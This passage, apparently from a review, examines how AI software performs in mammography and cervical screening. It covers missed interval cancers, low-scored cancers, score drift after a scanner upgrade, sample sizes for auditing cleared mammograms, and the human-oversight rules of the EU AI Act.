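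### Current software on earlier mammograms

Researchers have also run newer software on the mammograms taken before interval cancers. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* used Transpara on mammograms from four sites in southern Sweden, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) used a later version in Rogaland, Norway. Moshina and colleagues used an even newer version on tomosynthesis.

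| | Southern Sweden | Rogaland | Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 429 | 305 | 46 |
| Scores counted as a flag | 10 | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Flagged | 33% | 40% | 59% |
| Marked in the right place, with at least minimal signs | 19% | 18% | 33% |

The last row includes non-specific signs, which were unlikely to have led to a recall. Without them, the share falls to 8% in Rogaland and 22% in Bergen. The Bergen figure is based on only ten cancers.

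Koch and colleagues also counted the X-ray views in which the software had marked the right place. The marks were right in both views for 79% of cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but for only 22% of interval cancers with the top score. A radiologist who sees a mark in one view and no matching mark in the other has a good reason to dismiss it.

In an American study of tomosynthesis, software correctly located nearly a third of interval cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*. RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* adds that these cancers tended to be larger and were more likely to have spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them earlier might matter more. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a worse result in women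 with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, with software locating 3 of 18 interval cancers. Extra MRI scans had detected half of those 18, and some may not have been visible on a mammogram.

A programme has to choose which examinations to flag without knowing which women will later develop cancer. In the Swedish study, the possible reduction in interval cancers fell from 19.3% to 11.2% if the software could recall only 4% of women, and to 4.7% if it could recall only 1%. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested Vara, the software used in PRAIM, at several thresholds. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

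| Examinations flagged | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Interval cancers flagged | Flagged examinations without known cancer, per interval cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 42 |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 74 |
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 138 |

The flags apply to whole examinations, so some were probably right only by luck. Also, of the 147 interval cancers in the top 1%, at least one radiologist had already sent 51 to a consensus meeting, and doctors had examined 21 of those women further without finding cancer. An alert might not have changed the outcome for them.

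The shares flagged are therefore an upper limit on what screening could gain. To prevent an interval cancer, a flag has to be in the right place, the radiologist has to accept it among many false ones, and the clinic has to be able to find the tumour then. The 30% of interval cancers that the software marked correctly in Rogaland would still have to meet the last two conditions. MASAI, which tested the whole sequence, had 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

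### Cancers that software scores as low risk

Cancers missed by software matter most where it clears mammograms without a human reader. In the Norwegian data, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8%. Hovda and colleagues estimate that leaving all these examinations unread would have lowered sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%.

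The low-scored cancers were smaller and had less typical signs than those scored in the top 3%.

| Invasive cancers found at screening | Lowest-scored 70% | Top-scored 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Median diameter | 10 mm | 13 mm |
| Asymmetry as the main sign | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| Spiculated mass (with radiating lines) | 21.7% | 46.8% |
| Calcifications alone | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Grade III | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Triple-negative | 9.2% | 5.1% |

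A cancer with a low score can still be dangerous. About one in six of the low-scored invasive cancers was grade III. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software gave scores of 2, 6 and 7 out of 10 to three cancers without oestrogen or HER2 receptors, a type that tends to have a poorer prognosis.

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that the 15 cancers Lunit's software missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for 11 cancers that the software flagged but at least one radiologist missed. The cases came from enriched test sets, and the 14 radiologists who described them often disagreed about what they saw, so finer differences between the two groups are unreliable.

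The evidence is mixed on whether software misses more cancers in dense breasts. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes seven missed cancers, six of which were spiculated masses in dense breasts. But Koch and colleagues reviewed 24 cancers with low scores, and only 6 were in dense breasts. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, 94.7% of screen-detected cancers in extremely dense breasts got the top score, compared with 88.9% in the second-lowest density group. Radiologists had found all these cancers, so the figures may overstate how well software performs in dense breasts, where tissue hides more tumours from radiologists too. Density is also linked to false alarms. Among women with high scores in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, those without cancer had dense breasts more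 often than those with cancer.

Radiologists find some low-scored cancers easily. Both readers rated 12 of the 107 Norwegian cases as at least moderately suspicious. But in another 40, one reader called the mammogram normal and the other gave it the mildest abnormal grade. With a single reader, many of these 40 women might have received a normal result.

Comparison with earlier images may explain some of the detections. Koch and colleagues compared the 24 low-scored cancers with previous mammograms and found that 14 were new lesions and 5 were asymmetries that had grown. A radiologist who compares the images can notice such a change even if the lesion looks harmless by itself.

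The 107 cases include only cancers that people found at screening. Another 625 women in the low-scored group had interval cancers, about a third of all the interval cancers in the study. Many of these tumours were probably invisible or absent at screening, but both the radiologists and the software missed any that were visible. Having people read the low-scored mammograms, as PRAIM did, catches only some of the cancers that the software misses.

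### Changes that shift every score

A change in equipment can alter the software's scores for every woman screened afterwards, whereas a reader's mistake affects one woman at a time. In the best-documented British case, researchers in Aberdeen tested the program Mia on mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019, without using the results in anyone's care.

At the threshold its developer had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% in the actual service. Mia had not been evaluated on this model of Hologic scanner before. The developer then used some of the local data to set a new threshold. The researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four scanners, and that each date matched an upgrade to the scanner's own software.

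| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Threshold needed for Mia | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Mia itself had not changed. With a separate threshold for each scanner version, it recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, while the first reader recalled 5.4% and flagged 86.1%.

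Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, write that the upgrade made a barely visible change to the sharpness of the images. They describe the increase in recalls as about fourfold, although it seems closer to threefold from the monthly rates. In contrast, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that an AI system's specificity varied only from 89.2% to 89.9% across three makes of scanner in the UK. Even a system that performs consistently across manufacturers may need a new threshold when one of them upgrades its machines.

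The Aberdeen failure would have been hard to miss, because recalls would soon have overwhelmed clinics. A change that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. Suppose a service set its threshold at 0.43 for upgraded scanners and then applied it to a scanner still running the old version. Cancers scoring between 0.27 and 0.43 would go unflagged, and the only immediate sign would be a lighter workload.

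Such mixtures of versions are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024 and found seven models, each with between two and seven versions of the scanner software across its machines. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. One physics department tested 26 Hologic machines over 14 years and found up to six versions in use at once. The audit did not test AI on the images, so many of these differences may have no effect on the scores, but an upgrade that causes problems can't always be reversed.

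AI developers also update their products, and each new version needs the same scrutiny. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose a threshold. A small service might not have enough recent cases to repeat this after every upgrade.

In cytology, the corresponding risk comes from preparation and staining. A weak batch of stain could change which fields the ThinPrep Imaging System selects on every slide until someone notices.

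Images may also never reach the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study, a coding fault logged mammographers out of an old computer system after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the AI never received the images of 4,992 women. The AI could not read another 1,260 examinations that met its exclusion criteria. People read all these mammograms anyway. A service that relies on software to clear or flag images must make sure that an image without a result is never treated as clear of cancer.

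### Which errors each check can catch

In England, a second person briefly looks over the whole of every negative slide. This rapid review can catch location errors by the software as well as interpretation errors by the first reader, but in MAVARIC it would not have caught the four most serious cases on the slides that FocalPoint had cleared.

The American recheck of 10% of negative slides must include some from women at high risk. If laboratories chose all the slides at random, they could correct only about a tenth of their misses, so the recheck is more useful for measuring how often readers err than for correcting their misses. Rechecking the 15% of slides that FocalPoint ranks highest should find more missed disease per slide. This checks readers well but the software poorly, because a slide that the software wrongly ranks low will not be in the 15%. Only a random sample, or one chosen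 by different software, can reveal such a slide.

Test cases inserted into readers' normal work, like those Evans and colleagues used, measure how readers perform on the job. A programme could include cancers that its software fails to mark, to learn whether its readers have begun to trust the absence of a prompt. It would need safeguards to keep the test results out of real patients' records.

Staff can also use archived images to test a new version of the AI software before a clinic starts using it. To test the effect of a scanner upgrade, they need new images from the upgraded machine. British physicists already test scanners with a phantom, a block containing breast-like structures, but Mackenzie and colleagues warn that scanners may process phantom images differently from images of real breasts.

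A jump in the share of women the software flags can reveal a change in its scores without waiting for diagnoses, as it did at the London sites that tested Google's program. But Kelly and colleagues report that both the program's results and the readers' varied widely from week to week, which would make a small drift hard to recognise. The flag rate also hardly changes if the software loses only its ability to detect one kind of cancer. Missing 20 more cancers among 10,000 women would lower the rate by 0.2 percentage points.

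The cancer detection rate measures the outcome more directly, but it is imprecise. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and detects 6 cancers per 1,000 can expect to find 300 cancers, but this number typically varies by about 17 either way by chance. A 10% loss would be 30 cancers, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

### How many cleared mammograms to reread

Suppose a programme lets software clear the lowest-scored 70% of mammograms and has people reread a random sample of those cleared. In the Norwegian data, the 107 cancers were among about 712,000 examinations, or one in 6,650. The table shows how many cleared mammograms people would have to reread to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cancers, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

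| Rise in missed cancers | Cancers expected in the sample without a rise | Mammograms to reread |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 | 20,000 |
| Twofold | 9 | 60,000 |
| By half | 31 | 200,000 |

The calculation treats the number of cancers as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events. To detect a doubling, the programme would raise the alarm if its readers found at least 15 cancers in a sample where they expected 9. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about 4% of samples.

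A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would clear 70,000 of them. To detect a doubling in missed cancers within a year, it would have to reread nearly all of those 70,000 women's mammograms, which would undo most of the saving. If it reread only a tenth, it would need more than eight years to detect the doubling. It would expect to find one cancer in a year's sample, and even if misses had doubled, there would be a 12% chance of finding none.

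These estimates are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the people rereading the sample would find as many cancers as Norwegian double reading did. If they found only three-quarters as many, detecting a doubling would take 80,000 rereadings instead of 60,000. They could miss more cancers because cancer is so rare in the sample, which is known as the prevalence effect.

The programme could instead concentrate on the mammograms closest to the threshold. Of the 107 low-scored cancers, 86 had scores between the 50th and 70th percentiles. Rereading about 21,000 mammograms from this band could detect a doubling in the number of cancers there, but would miss a fault that gives some cancers very low scores.

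Waiting for interval cancers avoids the rereading but requires even more women. The low-scored group had 732 known cancers of both kinds. If the software missed another 107 that readers would otherwise have found, and all of them later appeared as interval cancers, the total would rise by only 15%. Detecting that rise would take about 300,000 cleared women and two years of follow-up. However, if misses doubled in the programme with 100,000 women, it would miss only about 11 more cancers a year.

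Cervical laboratories could use smaller samples because precancer is more common. In MAVARIC, 10 of the 4,569 slides that FocalPoint cleared came from women with CIN2+, or about one in 460. A laboratory with that rate could detect a doubling of it by rereading around 4,000 cleared slides, provided its readers recognised the abnormalities and biopsies confirmed them. A laboratory that cleared only routine samples would need to reread more slides.

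### What the law asks of the human check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

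The Act counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, as is usual for software that helps to diagnose cancer. The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

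Article 14 does not require a person to look at every image, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. It also sets no limit on how often overseers may miss the software's errors. A developer might try to comply with a warning in the manual and a button for rejecting the output, but the experiments with readers suggest that this would not be enough, since readers followed wrong advice even when they were free to reject it.

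The FDA's approval of FocalPoint lets US laboratories report some cervical smears as negative without human reading. Federal law, however, requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, so a clinic can use software to sort its worklist or mark suspicious areas, but cannot let it clear a woman by itself.

The British breast screening programme requires two human readers, as Kelly and colleagues note, so its guidelines would have to change before software could replace one. A 2022 review for the UK National Screening Committee found too little evidence to support using AI in routine breast screening. In cervical screening, MAVARIC's evidence on clearing the safest slides predates England's move to testing for HPV first, and would not justify clearing slides from women known to have HPV.
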